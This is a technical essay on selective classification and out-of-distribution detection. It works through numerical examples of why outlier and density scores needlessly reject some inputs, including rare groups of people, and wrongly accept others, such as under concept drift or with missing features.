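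$$\text{error rate of single labels} = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. If 2% of sets are empty, 78% have one label and 20% have two, the error rate on the one-label sets is $0.03/0.78$, or 3.8%. If no sets are empty and half have one label, it is 10%, which is higher than $\varepsilon$. The method is unusual among those with a novelty test because it gives an error rate for the predictions that the model actually makes.

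Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest estimating this rate from a batch of unlabelled inputs by counting the empty sets and the sets with one answer. This is convenient, but it fails if the batch contains OOD inputs. For example, adding 20 OOD inputs that all get empty sets to 1,000 familiar inputs with the shares above lowers the estimate from 3.8% to 1.4%, although the model has accepted the same 780 answers with the same errors. Adding 100 such inputs makes the estimate negative, which is impossible for an error rate and so at least reveals the problem.

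### Streams with OOD inputs

A deployed classifier may receive both familiar inputs, some of which it will misclassify, and OOD inputs, for which none of its labels is right. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) calls the task of rejecting both the misclassified and the OOD inputs SCOD, short for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. It reports that better OOD detection often worsens performance on this task. A likely reason, mentioned in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), is that standard OOD detectors tend to reject familiar inputs that the classifier would get wrong. In a pure detection test these rejections count as mistakes, so a detector that stops making them scores better but lets more wrong answers through.

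Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the best rule for such a mixture. Their objective gives weight $1-\alpha$ to the average loss on accepted familiar inputs and weight $\alpha$ to the share of OOD inputs accepted, and it requires the model to accept at least a share $t$ of familiar inputs. The best rule puts a threshold on

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)},$$

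where $r(x)$ is the classifier's expected loss at a familiar input, and $p_O$ and $p_I$ are the densities of OOD and familiar inputs.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9. An input with an expected loss of 0.30 and a density ratio of 0.1 scores 0.39. A second input, with an expected loss of 0.02 and a density ratio of 0.5, scores 0.47, so the rule rejects it before the first. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the weight falls to 0.225, the scores become 0.32 and 0.13, and the order reverses.

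An outlier score estimates only $p_I$. Using it in place of the ratio assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly, which would make the ratio proportional to $1/p_I$. This assumption fails badly for the dogs in Li and colleagues' test. The dogs overlapped with the cats in feature space, so $p_O$ was high where an outlier score is low.

Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the best rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. The same training set is compatible with OOD inputs in any location, and the best rule is different for each. Their remedy is to record unlabelled inputs during deployment and train a second classifier to tell them from the training inputs, which gives an estimate of how much more common an input is in deployment than in training. If a share $\pi$ of the recorded inputs is OOD and this relative frequency is $w(x)$, then

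$$\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} = \frac{w(x) - (1-\pi)}{\pi}.$$

For example, if 10% of the recorded inputs are OOD and an input is five times as common in deployment as in training, the ratio is $(5-0.9)/0.1 = 41$. An input equally common in both has a ratio of 1.

The rule estimates $r(x)$ as one minus the classifier's highest probability, so this part has the same weakness as Chow's rule. A rare in-distribution input may get a confident wrong label, and if OOD inputs are even rarer in that region, the density ratio is also low and the model accepts the input. Estimating $r(x)$ with a Bayesian learner's total uncertainty would help, because total uncertainty includes the expected regret.

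## Inputs the rule rejects without need

A model can predict well on an input that has a high outlier score. Rejecting the input is needless if the expected regret from predicting is lower than the loss from rejecting. The clearest case is when the model's builder knows the form of the relation between inputs and outputs, because training examples far from the input can then determine the answer.

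### Known structure

Suppose a builder fits a straight line to 100 points spaced evenly between 0 and 1, with label noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, so a query at $x = 3$ has a Mahalanobis distance of about 8.7. No training input is more than 1.7 from the mean on that scale, so almost any threshold on distance would reject the query. But by the variance formula for a fitted line, the standard error of the fitted mean at 3 is only

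$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{1 + 75}{100}} = 0.087,$$

where 75 is the squared distance. This is nearly nine times the standard error at the centre of the data, but still less than the noise in a single label.

Under squared loss, the expected regret at input 3 is 0.0076. If the penalty for rejecting an input is 0.05, a rule based on regret accepts every input up to about 6.9, while a quantile threshold that keeps 95% of familiar inputs rejects everything above 0.975.

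All of this assumes that the line is straight. A spring stretches in proportion to its load, so measurements at light loads determine how far it will stretch under heavier ones. This holds only until a load is heavy enough to deform the spring permanently, and measurements at light loads give little indication of when that will happen.

Suppose the true relation contains an extra term, $0.1\,x(x-1)$. Between 0 and 1 the size of this term never exceeds 0.025, a quarter of the noise. A standard significance test for curvature would detect it in about 11% of samples, and would report curvature in 5% of samples even if the relation were perfectly straight. The builder would need about 1,400 points in the same interval for an 80% chance of detecting it. At $x = 3$ the term adds 0.6, about seven times the standard error. The model's own error bar does not account for this possibility because it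 is calculated on the assumption that the relation is straight. The outlier score is high whether or not the term exists, so it protects against a wrong model form but also leads to the rejection of good predictions when the form is right.

Suppose the builder assumes a straight line and ignores the $x(x-1)$ term, whose coefficient $c$ was 0.1 above. This adds about $38c^2$ to the squared error at 3. With a rejection cost of 0.05, predicting is better than rejecting only if $c$ is smaller than about 0.03. The 100 labels can't establish that $c$ is this small, because they estimate it with a standard error of 0.13. The builder needs a reason from outside the data, such as a physical law.

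A builder without such knowledge can add a squared term to the model, which raises the standard error at 3 to about 0.83. A rule based on regret then rejects the query too.

### Extreme but clear members of a class

A classifier can be right far from its training data even if the exact relation is unknown, because it only has to put an input on the right side of a boundary. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a way of calibrating ensembles of classifiers, gives the example of predicting from temperature whether an electronic component fails. The training data cover 10 to 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C has failed. A component at 500 °C is far outside this range, but anyone who knows a little about electronics would expect it to fail.

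Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) point out in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that a linear classifier cannot have high epistemic uncertainty about an input far from its decision boundary, however far that input is from the training data.

A logistic classifier with one input variable shows why. Suppose the log odds of class A are $bx$, and $b$ is estimated to be 2 with a standard error of 0.4. At $x = 0.5$ the log odds are $1 \pm 0.2$, so the probability of A lies roughly between 0.69 and 0.77. At $x = 5$ the log odds are $10 \pm 2$, so the probability lies roughly between 0.9997 and 0.99999. Although the log odds are ten times as uncertain as before, almost no uncertainty about the probability remains. The remaining uncertainty far from the boundary is whether the estimate of $b$ has the wrong sign, and the chance of that here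 is less than one in a million.

With several variables, the direction of an input matters as well as its distance. Suppose an ensemble has three linear members. Their log odds for class A rise by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 per unit along a direction $v$, in which A becomes steadily more common, and change by −0.2, 0 and 0.2 per unit along a perpendicular direction $u$. All three members give A a probability above 0.999 ten units out along $v$, but they give 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 ten units out along $u$. If the training inputs are equally spread in both directions, these two inputs have the same outlier score.

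Heiss and colleagues argue that uncertainty should usually be higher along $u$ but shouldn't vanish along $v$, because trends in real data do not always continue. Their method can keep some uncertainty along $v$ by multiplying each member's deviation from the average log odds by a constant. With a constant of 6, the slopes along $v$ become −0.2, 1.0 and 2.2, so ten units out one member gives A a probability of only 0.12 while the other two still give it a probability close to 1. The method picks the constant that best fits held-out labels. If the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, they include few inputs that far out, so the uncertainty there is still extrapolated.

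Medical data suggest that outliers are often no harder to classify than other inputs. Houston and Cosma (2023), in *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty*, depict two patients who are about equally unusual, but one is easier to classify because it lies beyond the far edge of the correct class, while the other lies towards the opposing class. They trained a range of classifiers on public medical datasets and checked whether more unusual patients were misclassified more often. A rise of one standard deviation in the outlier score increased the odds of an error by 13% for logistic regression. The same rise lowered the odds for AdaBoost, quadratic discriminant analysis and a neural network, and had no significant effect for five other classifiers.

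This is weaker evidence against density scores than it seems, because Houston and Cosma's score, like the local outlier factor, can be low in a region with very few examples.

It worked better to compute a patient's outlier score separately for each class and measure how equal the scores were. The more equal they were, the more often every one of the classifiers was wrong. A builder can use this comparison to find needless rejections, since an extreme but clear member of a class is far from its own class and much farther from the others. The comparison doesn't prove that a rejection was needless, because an input from a class missing from the training data may also be closer to one known class than to the rest.

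### Harmless changes of style or equipment

Some changes to the inputs do not change the correct labels. Li and colleagues give the examples of noisy images, images from different hospitals, and a move from handwritten to typed digits. They argue that people may then want a model that still gives the right answer, rather than one that only reports that the input is different. Image classifiers are largely designed to do this. A convolutional network, for example, is built to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, so using its predicted probabilities to detect a change in the object's position works against the design.

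An outlier score can add up many small changes, none of which matters. Suppose a score is the Mahalanobis distance over 50 independent, normally distributed features, with a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar scans. If a hospital's new scanner shifts every feature by half a standard deviation, the average squared distance rises from 50 to 62.5. The rule then rejects about 32% of scans, or 98% if the shift is a full standard deviation, even though the classifier may be just as accurate as before.

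This appears as a sudden jump in rejections from one source, often on the day someone changed a device or setting. Subtracting the new scanner's average from each feature would bring the rejection rate back to 5%. But it would also hide a real change in the patients, such as a hospital that receives more severe cases, so the builder needs some labelled scans from the new source to tell a change in scanner from a change in patients.

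Trying to make a classifier better at spotting unfamiliar inputs can also make it worse at handling harmless changes. *Outlier exposure* adds a second set of images to the training data, drawn from elsewhere, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x'$ is an outlier image, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes, that term is smallest when the classifier gives each of them a probability of 0.1 on every outlier.

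Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection of most test sets of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It lowered accuracy by over 10% on inputs with covariate shift, where the correct label is still one of the ten training classes, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

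Lower confidence alone can't explain the loss of accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. Outlier exposure must have changed which class that was for some images, perhaps because the network stopped relying on features that the outliers share with the shifted images.

This drawback comes from outlier exposure, not from outlier scores in general. Computing distances from the features of a trained network doesn't change its predictions. A harmless change in the inputs then reduces coverage, but the accepted answers are no worse than they would be without the rule.

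### Rare groups of people

A density score can reject people from a small group more often just because the group is small. Suppose 80% of the training data come from one group and 20% from another, and one variable separates them into two clusters of the same normal shape. At any given distance from a cluster's centre, the density is a quarter as high in the smaller group's cluster as in the larger group's. A threshold that rejects 5% of people overall rejects 2.7% of the larger group and 14.3% of the smaller one. With the same 80/20 split, the rule would still reject 14.3% of the smaller group even if the training data included a million examples from it.

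In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) measured such differences using the reconstruction error of a neural network as the outlier score. The network was not given the group variable. They used the score to flag cases for inspection, such as abusive tweets or overdue credit-card accounts, but a rejection rule with the same score and threshold would reject the same people. They sampled each dataset so that one group was four times as large as the other and 5% of each group were true cases.

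| Data | Larger group | Flagged | Smaller group | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Mainstream dialect | 3.7% | African-American dialect | 10.2% |
| Credit-card clients | Over 25 | 4.5% | 25 or under | 6.4% |
| Census records | Men | 3.6% | Women | 4.3% |
| Web adverts | Assigned at random | 2.9% | Assigned at random | 3.2% |
| Simulated | Majority | 2.6% | Minority | 12.8% |

The advert data serve as a control, since groups assigned at random should differ only by chance. The gap for tweets is far larger than chance would produce. The score mostly picked out unusual language and was nearly useless for finding abusive tweets, with an AUROC of 0.57 for the mainstream dialect and 0.55 for the African-American one.

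Shekhar and colleagues did not measure how often a classifier would have been wrong about the flagged people, so their rates don't show how many of the rejections would have been needless. That number depends on whether examples from the larger group apply to the smaller one. If missed payments predict default in the same way at 24 as at 44, a model can learn what it needs about younger clients from the records of older ones. But a word can be an insult in one dialect and friendly in another. Examples from the first dialect then help little with the second, and there is good reason to reject inputs in the second if the classifier was trained on few examples of it.

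The choice of score can reverse which group the rule rejects more often. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of true outliers, then removed up to 80% of one group at random. An isolation forest flagged the thinned group more often and made more false alarms there, because random cuts isolate scattered points quickly. Reconstruction error had a similar but milder effect. The local outlier factor flagged the thinned group less often, because outliers no longer stand out from their neighbours when the whole group is sparse.

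However, the local outlier factor does not generally flag members of small groups less often. When Ding and colleagues split one group into many small clusters, it flagged more and more of that group, and eventually nobody from the other. They also scored the same people they had used to fit the scores, whereas a rejection rule scores new people, so these effects may differ in size for a rejection rule.

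*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) studies rules that use a confidence score, withholding a prediction when the entropy of the class probabilities is high. It notes that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions can widen existing disparities. These rules can also fail a group by accepting too many wrong predictions about it.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested rejection by confidence on five image and text datasets in which classifiers tend to learn a misleading shortcut. One dataset contains chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube and then miss the fluid in patients not yet treated.

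On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The error rate therefore fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next-worst. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier rejected more inputs.

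Accuracy can fall in this way when the classifier is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. Suppose it is right about 60 of 100 people in a group, and 30 of its 40 errors are among its 50 most confident predictions. Rejecting the other 50 people lowers the group's accuracy from 60% to 40%. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups contained disproportionately many such confident errors. When they trained classifiers to be about equally accurate in every group before any rejection, rejecting by confidence improved accuracy in each group. That training requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

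The simplest way to equalise rejection is to set a separate threshold for each group, so that the rule rejects 5% of each. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) develops a method that lets the builder choose each group's rejection rate. The rates can differ, and the paper suggests a higher one for disadvantaged groups if a person reviews the rejected cases. However, separate thresholds require knowing each new person's group, and Shekhar and colleagues point out that using this information in a decision is unlawful in many settings, such as employment.

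The paper's method uses group membership only during training. It penalises any correlation between the outlier score and the group, and is designed to preserve the ranking of people within each group. On the tweets, it brought the flag rates to 4.9% and 5.3%. It changed little on the credit-card data, where it flagged 4.7% of older clients and 6.6% of younger ones.

Equal rejection rates are a doubtful goal for a score that is meant to measure ignorance. In the example with an 80–20 split, rejecting 5% of each group means accepting members of the smaller group at a quarter of the density required for the larger one. That does no harm if the same relation holds in both groups or if the smaller group already has plenty of examples. Otherwise it replaces rejections with errors for the people whom equal rates were supposed to help. Collecting more labels from the smaller group avoids this problem.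 If both groups had the same number of examples, the same density score would reject 5% of each, and the classifier would also have learned more about the people it now accepts.

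## Inputs the rule accepts and should reject

A rule based on an outlier score can also accept an input whose prediction is bad. This is often worse than a needless rejection, because nobody gets a warning. An input can have both a low score and a bad prediction for several unrelated reasons, and each needs its own check.

### Functions that vary faster than the data can show

Suppose the true relation between input and label is $\sin(20x)$, which completes a full wave every 0.314 units, and a model predicts at each input by averaging the labels in a window 0.3 wide. The window covers almost a whole wave, so the highs and lows nearly cancel. For a window of width $w$, the average is

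$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{x-w/2}^{x+w/2} \sin(20t)\,dt = \frac{\sin(10w)}{10w}\,\sin(20x).$$

At $w = 0.3$ the factor in front of the sine is $\sin(3)/3$, or about 0.05, so the predicted wave has only about 5% of the true wave's height, whether the window contains a thousand training points or ten million. The average regret under squared loss is about 0.45, only slightly better than the 0.5 from predicting zero everywhere.

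If the training inputs cover the range evenly, their density is the same everywhere, so a density score cannot single out any of these predictions. The variance formula for averaging nearby labels also fails. With 100 labels in the window and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives 0.0001, which is more than 4,000 times too small. Estimating the noise from the labels in the window raises the result to about 0.005, because the estimate wrongly includes the wave's variation as noise, but this is still about 90 times too small.

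How much data counts as sparse depends on how fast the function varies. If a model needs ten labels per window to average out the noise, it needs about 330 training points per unit of $x$ for $\sin(20x)$, where a window of 0.03 keeps 98.5% of the wave's amplitude. For $\sin(x)$, a window of 0.6 keeps the same share, so about 17 points per unit are enough. The difference grows with the number of input variables. A function that varies 20 times as fast along each of three variables requires 8,000 times as many points.

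Chemists call a similar problem an activity cliff, where two nearly identical molecules have very different effects. An applicability domain based on similarity would accept either molecule if the other was in the training data.

Narrowing the window can fix this problem without changing the score, but only if the training points are close enough together to reveal the wave. Kotelevskii and colleagues set the window in NUQ by cross-validation, which would choose a narrower one here. With the same data, a window of 0.03 holds about ten points and cuts the average regret from 0.45 to about 0.003. But if the training points lie on a regular grid with a spacing of 0.314, each point falls at the same place on the wave, so all the labels agree apart from noise and cross-validation supports a flat line.

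Limiting how fast a network can change does not solve the problem either. The upper bound in the constraint that Mukhoti and colleagues use keeps the features from changing too quickly with the input, but it does not limit how quickly the true relation changes. A model whose output can rise by at most 1 per unit of $x$ can reproduce no more than 8% of the height of $\sin(20x)$.

The builder can detect this failure by measuring the label several times at one input. Those labels differ only by noise, so in the example their standard deviation is 0.1, while labels from the whole window have a standard deviation of 0.71. This large difference means the function changes within the window. If the builder can't repeat a measurement, they can collect new labels at random positions between the training points and check the errors where the density is high.

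### Features the network never learned

An outlier score computed from a network's features can miss a difference that is obvious in the input. Li and colleagues tested a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks on images of dogs. The classifier was 95% accurate on its own three classes, but its features barely distinguished dogs from those classes (AUROC 0.537).

Using the classifier's confidence instead doesn't help, because the network computes it from the same features. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on only cars and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

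An input that has a correct label can also get a low outlier score and a wrong prediction. If a classifier of chest X-rays has learned to detect the chest tube rather than the fluid, an untreated patient's scan may have much the same features as a healthy person's. If so, its outlier score is low and the prediction is wrong. A defender of the score could say that it had no ignorance to measure in the dog example, because none of those labels is right for a dog and the regret is therefore zero, but that defense does not apply to the X-ray.

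Li and colleagues measured how much of the error in OOD detection comes from missing features. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of OOD images: photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and plants and animals (iNaturalist). Their test works as follows:

1. Compute the features of familiar and OOD images.
2. Train a linear classifier, the *oracle*, to tell the two apart, and measure its AUROC on held-out images. One minus this AUROC is the error due to *indistinguishable features*.
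3. Measure the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on all the features.
4. Apply principal component analysis to the familiar and OOD features together, and keep 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gives the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. The improvement over step 3 is the error due to *irrelevant features*.

Suppose the oracle reaches 0.92, and the Mahalanobis distance reaches 0.75 on all features and 0.88 on the best components. Indistinguishable features account for 0.08 of the total error of 0.25 on all features, and irrelevant features account for 0.13. The remaining 0.04 has some other cause, such as the shape of the distance measure.

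In the tests, keeping only the best components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The networks had often learned features that distinguished the OOD images, but the distance also included hundreds of features that did not, and these obscured the difference.

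A builder can't simply keep the best components, because finding them requires OOD images and the choice doesn't carry over from one kind of OOD image to another. The 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two methods designed to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data, improved detection little or not at all for the transformers and sometimes made it worse.

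Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is too strong for a linear classifier. If the OOD features formed a shell around the familiar ones, no straight boundary could separate them, but the Mahalanobis distance could easily tell them apart. The oracle's error is better treated as an estimate of the information the features lack.

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more of the missing features, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested 12 networks, up to a very large transformer (ViT-G/14 DINOv2) trained on internet-scale data. Even with that transformer, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best practical score performed much worse than the oracle. When they set a threshold on the highest class probability to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the large transformer.

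A network's pretraining data matters as much as its size. Among 54 networks, detection improved roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%, and above that it depended more on the pretraining data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than others with about the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD was drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection than ImageNet, so its images weren't really new to those networks.

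Mukhoti and colleagues would reply that feature density works if training keeps different inputs apart, as their method DDU tries to do. Their results partly support this. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, DDU's AUROC was 0.979 against house numbers but 0.913 against CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other objects but look much more like the training images. An ordinary network's entropy reached 0.894 on CIFAR-100, so DDU's advantage there was small. Preserving pixel distances also does not help separate a dog from cats that are close to it in pixels.

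A builder can run the oracle test on examples of the inputs that would do the most harm if the model accepted them. If a linear classifier can't separate the features of these inputs from those of familiar ones, an outlier score on the same features will probably fail too, and the builder needs features from another layer or network. If the classifier succeeds where the score fails, the features contain the necessary information and the distance measure is at fault.

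Such a check covers only the kinds of input the builder thought of. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Densities that depend on the coordinates

A density score can fail even if the builder knows the density exactly, because the density depends on how the inputs are recorded. Suppose a laboratory measures the concentration of a substance in blood, the median is 1, and the natural logarithm of the concentration follows a standard normal distribution. Concentrations of 0.1 and 10 are equally far from the median on the logarithmic scale, where both have a density of 0.028. On the original scale, the density is 0.40 at the median, 0.28 at 0.1 and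 0.0028 at 10, so a threshold of 0.01 would accept the low concentration as fairly ordinary and reject the high one.

The general rule is that densities fall where a change of coordinates stretches the inputs apart and rise where it pushes them together. If $z = f(x)$ for an increasing function $f$, then

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{f'(x)}.$$

Now let $f$ be the cumulative distribution function of $x$, which gives the share of inputs below $x$. Its slope is the density $p_X(x)$, so $p_Z(z) = 1$ everywhere between 0 and 1. For a standard normal input, the density is 0.40 at 0 and 0.00013 at 4. These points become 0.5 and 0.99997 in the new coordinates, both with density 1. The change loses no information, because each $z$ corresponds to exactly one $x$, but no input is an outlier by density any more.

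Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, extend this to any number of variables by transforming each variable given the ones before it. They also prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any ranking by density, including the reverse of the original. With two or more variables, such a change can swap the densities of a typical input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

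One example uses the usual red, green and blue values, with no change of coordinates. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, and almost all the others are nearly black. Most people would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a density score does not. The nearly black pixels are spread over a range of colours with 1,000 times the volume, so both kinds have the same density. The score picks out only a few pixels of one particular dark grey.

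*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples in which a search for low-density signals among background events fails after a change of coordinates. The Mahalanobis distance is safer than these examples suggest, because it stays the same when the units change or the variables are mixed linearly, but it does change when a variable is replaced by its logarithm.

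The best answer to this objection is that a model learns from the number of examples within a distance over which the relation barely changes, and that number does not depend on the coordinates as long as the distance is adjusted to match. In the flat coordinates above, large values of $x$ are squeezed together near $z = 1$. A relation that changes at a steady rate in $x$ changes about 7,500 times as fast in $z$ at $x = 4$, compared with 2.5 times as fast at $x = 0$. The density no longer shows that examples are scarce, but the relation has become very steep, so a window of fixed width fails there for the same reason as in the sine example. Density is a sensible score in coordinates where equal distances mean roughly equal changes in the labels. Choosing those coordinates takes knowledge of the relation, which the inputs alone can't supply.

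Another option is to score inputs by the ratio of two densities, one for familiar inputs and one for OOD inputs. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same slope, so the ratio stays the same. Le Lan and Dinh favour this approach, but it requires a guess about where OOD inputs will fall. Using a plain density score amounts to guessing that they are spread evenly, and what counts as even depends on the coordinates.

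A simple check is to transform the inputs without losing information, such as by taking logarithms of all positive variables, then refit the density and reset the threshold to give the same rejection rate. If the rule now rejects very different inputs, its decisions depend heavily on the choice of scale, and the builder needs a reason for that choice.

### Generative models and simple images

The weakness of density became well known in 2018 through an experiment with *deep generative models*, networks that learn the distribution of their training images and can produce new ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it gave to photographs of house numbers. They reported density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 images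 averaged 3.464 and the house-number photographs averaged 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the log density of the house-number photographs was higher by about 3,300 bits on average.

The same thing happened with three kinds of generative model, and when models trained on images of clothes were given handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density, as one would hope.

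Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variances of the two sets of images. Suppose familiar inputs have 100 independent, normally distributed variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, while OOD inputs have the same means but a variance of only 0.25. The average squared distance from the centre is 100 for familiar inputs and 25 for OOD ones. Density under the familiar distribution falls with distance from the centre, so a density score wrongly ranks almost every OOD input above almost every familiar one.

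Simple images resemble the low-variance inputs in this example. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images got the highest densities and complex ones the lowest. It corrected the density for an estimate of the image's complexity, and the corrected score detected out-of-distribution images about as well as the best methods of the time.

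Newer models have the same weakness. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. In Li and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting iNaturalist images but failed badly at detecting textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions without having trained on them. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes density-based generative models as weaker detectors than models built for the task.

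One proposed fix is to reject inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that familiar inputs belong to a *typical set*, which need not include the point of highest density. In the example with 100 variables, nearly all familiar inputs have a squared distance between 60 and 150, so 25 is clearly atypical. Their test caught several of the image sets that a density threshold had missed.

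Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on what one measures. The point at the centre is atypical if we measure its distance from the centre, which is zero, but typical if we measure the average of its 100 variables, which is also zero. Le Lan and Dinh add that in coordinates where the density is flat, every input passes the typicality test. The test is also poorly suited to a rule meant to reject uncertain predictions. A straight-line model is most certain at the centre of its training inputs, so the test would reject the inputs that such a model predicts best.

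A density model that fits the training data better does not reliably fix these failures. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, with one component per class and a shared covariance matrix. They then gradually replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. At each step the mixture fitted familiar images worse and detected ImageNet-OOD images better. They also compared generative models of another kind, which were trained on photographs of faces and differed in size. As the fit improved, detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved and then got worse.

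A likely reason is that a well-fitted covariance matrix gives great weight to directions in which familiar inputs hardly vary. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 and another has one of 1. A deviation of 0.03 on the narrow feature adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, while a deviation of 2 on the wide one adds only 4. If we move the matrix a tenth of the way towards the identity, the same deviations add 0.009 and 4. Whether this helps depends on which features OOD inputs differ in. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, also notes that low-variance directions can dominate the density and give OOD inputs higher values than familiar ones.

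Li and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example without estimation error. Familiar inputs are normal with mean 0 and OOD inputs are normal with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true density of familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that puts the mean of familiar inputs far below zero fits them badly, but it ranks larger inputs as more unusual and reaches 0.92. The same model would reach only 0.08 if the OOD inputs had a mean of −2, so its advantage depends on where the OOD inputs happen to be.

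A builder can expose the failure by looking at the familiar inputs with the lowest outlier scores as well as those with the highest. If the lowest-scoring images are blank or blurry, the score is largely measuring simplicity. The builder can also quantify this by comparing scores with the sizes of the compressed image files.

### Changed labels under unchanged inputs

Sometimes the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, which is usually called *concept drift*. Suppose a model has learned from ten million examples that red has a probability of 0.9 in some region, and it predicts red there. If the probability later falls to 0.1, the regret rises from 0 to 0.8, but new inputs still land among millions of old ones, so their outlier scores are as low as before.

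An outlier score depends only on the input, so if the relation between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not, the distribution of scores stays the same, however the score is refined. This also holds for an average or any other summary of many scores. An alarm based on them goes off equally often whether or not the relation has changed, which is an AUROC of 0.5. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves this for systems that rank shares and illustrates it with CIFAR-10. Estimates of the model's error, pooled over 10,000 images, detected corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

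In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans. Four monitors tracked the borrowers' features, the credit scores, and the entropy and confidence of the predictions. All four responded when Solozobov altered the features, but none changed when only the relation between features and defaults did. Both experiments were bound to come out this way because the changed labels never entered the calculation, so they confirm the argument but don't show how often it matters.

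In the rule's defense, this limit applies to every measure of uncertainty that relies on old labels. A Bayesian model trained on the same ten million examples would be wrong with equal certainty. The limit would also matter less if changes in the relation usually came with changes in the inputs. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that methods for detecting drift without labels rely on this assumption.

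Evidence from tabular data is discouraging. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models in one place or period and tested them in another. They found 169 pairs of training and test settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, a change in the relation between inputs and labels explained more than half of the loss, and a change in the inputs explained the rest. They expect this to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label.

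In one case, a model trained on Californian census records predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 with 81.7% accuracy in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well a person speaks English raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and shrank the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1. Most of what had looked like a different relation between the inputs and income was therefore due to a missing variable.

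This is a partial defence of outlier scores. Once English ability is among the inputs, people who combine it with other characteristics in unusual ways have fewer close neighbours in the Californian data, so an outlier score has something to detect. But the builder has to know which variable is missing, and needs labels from the new place to discover that one is missing at all.

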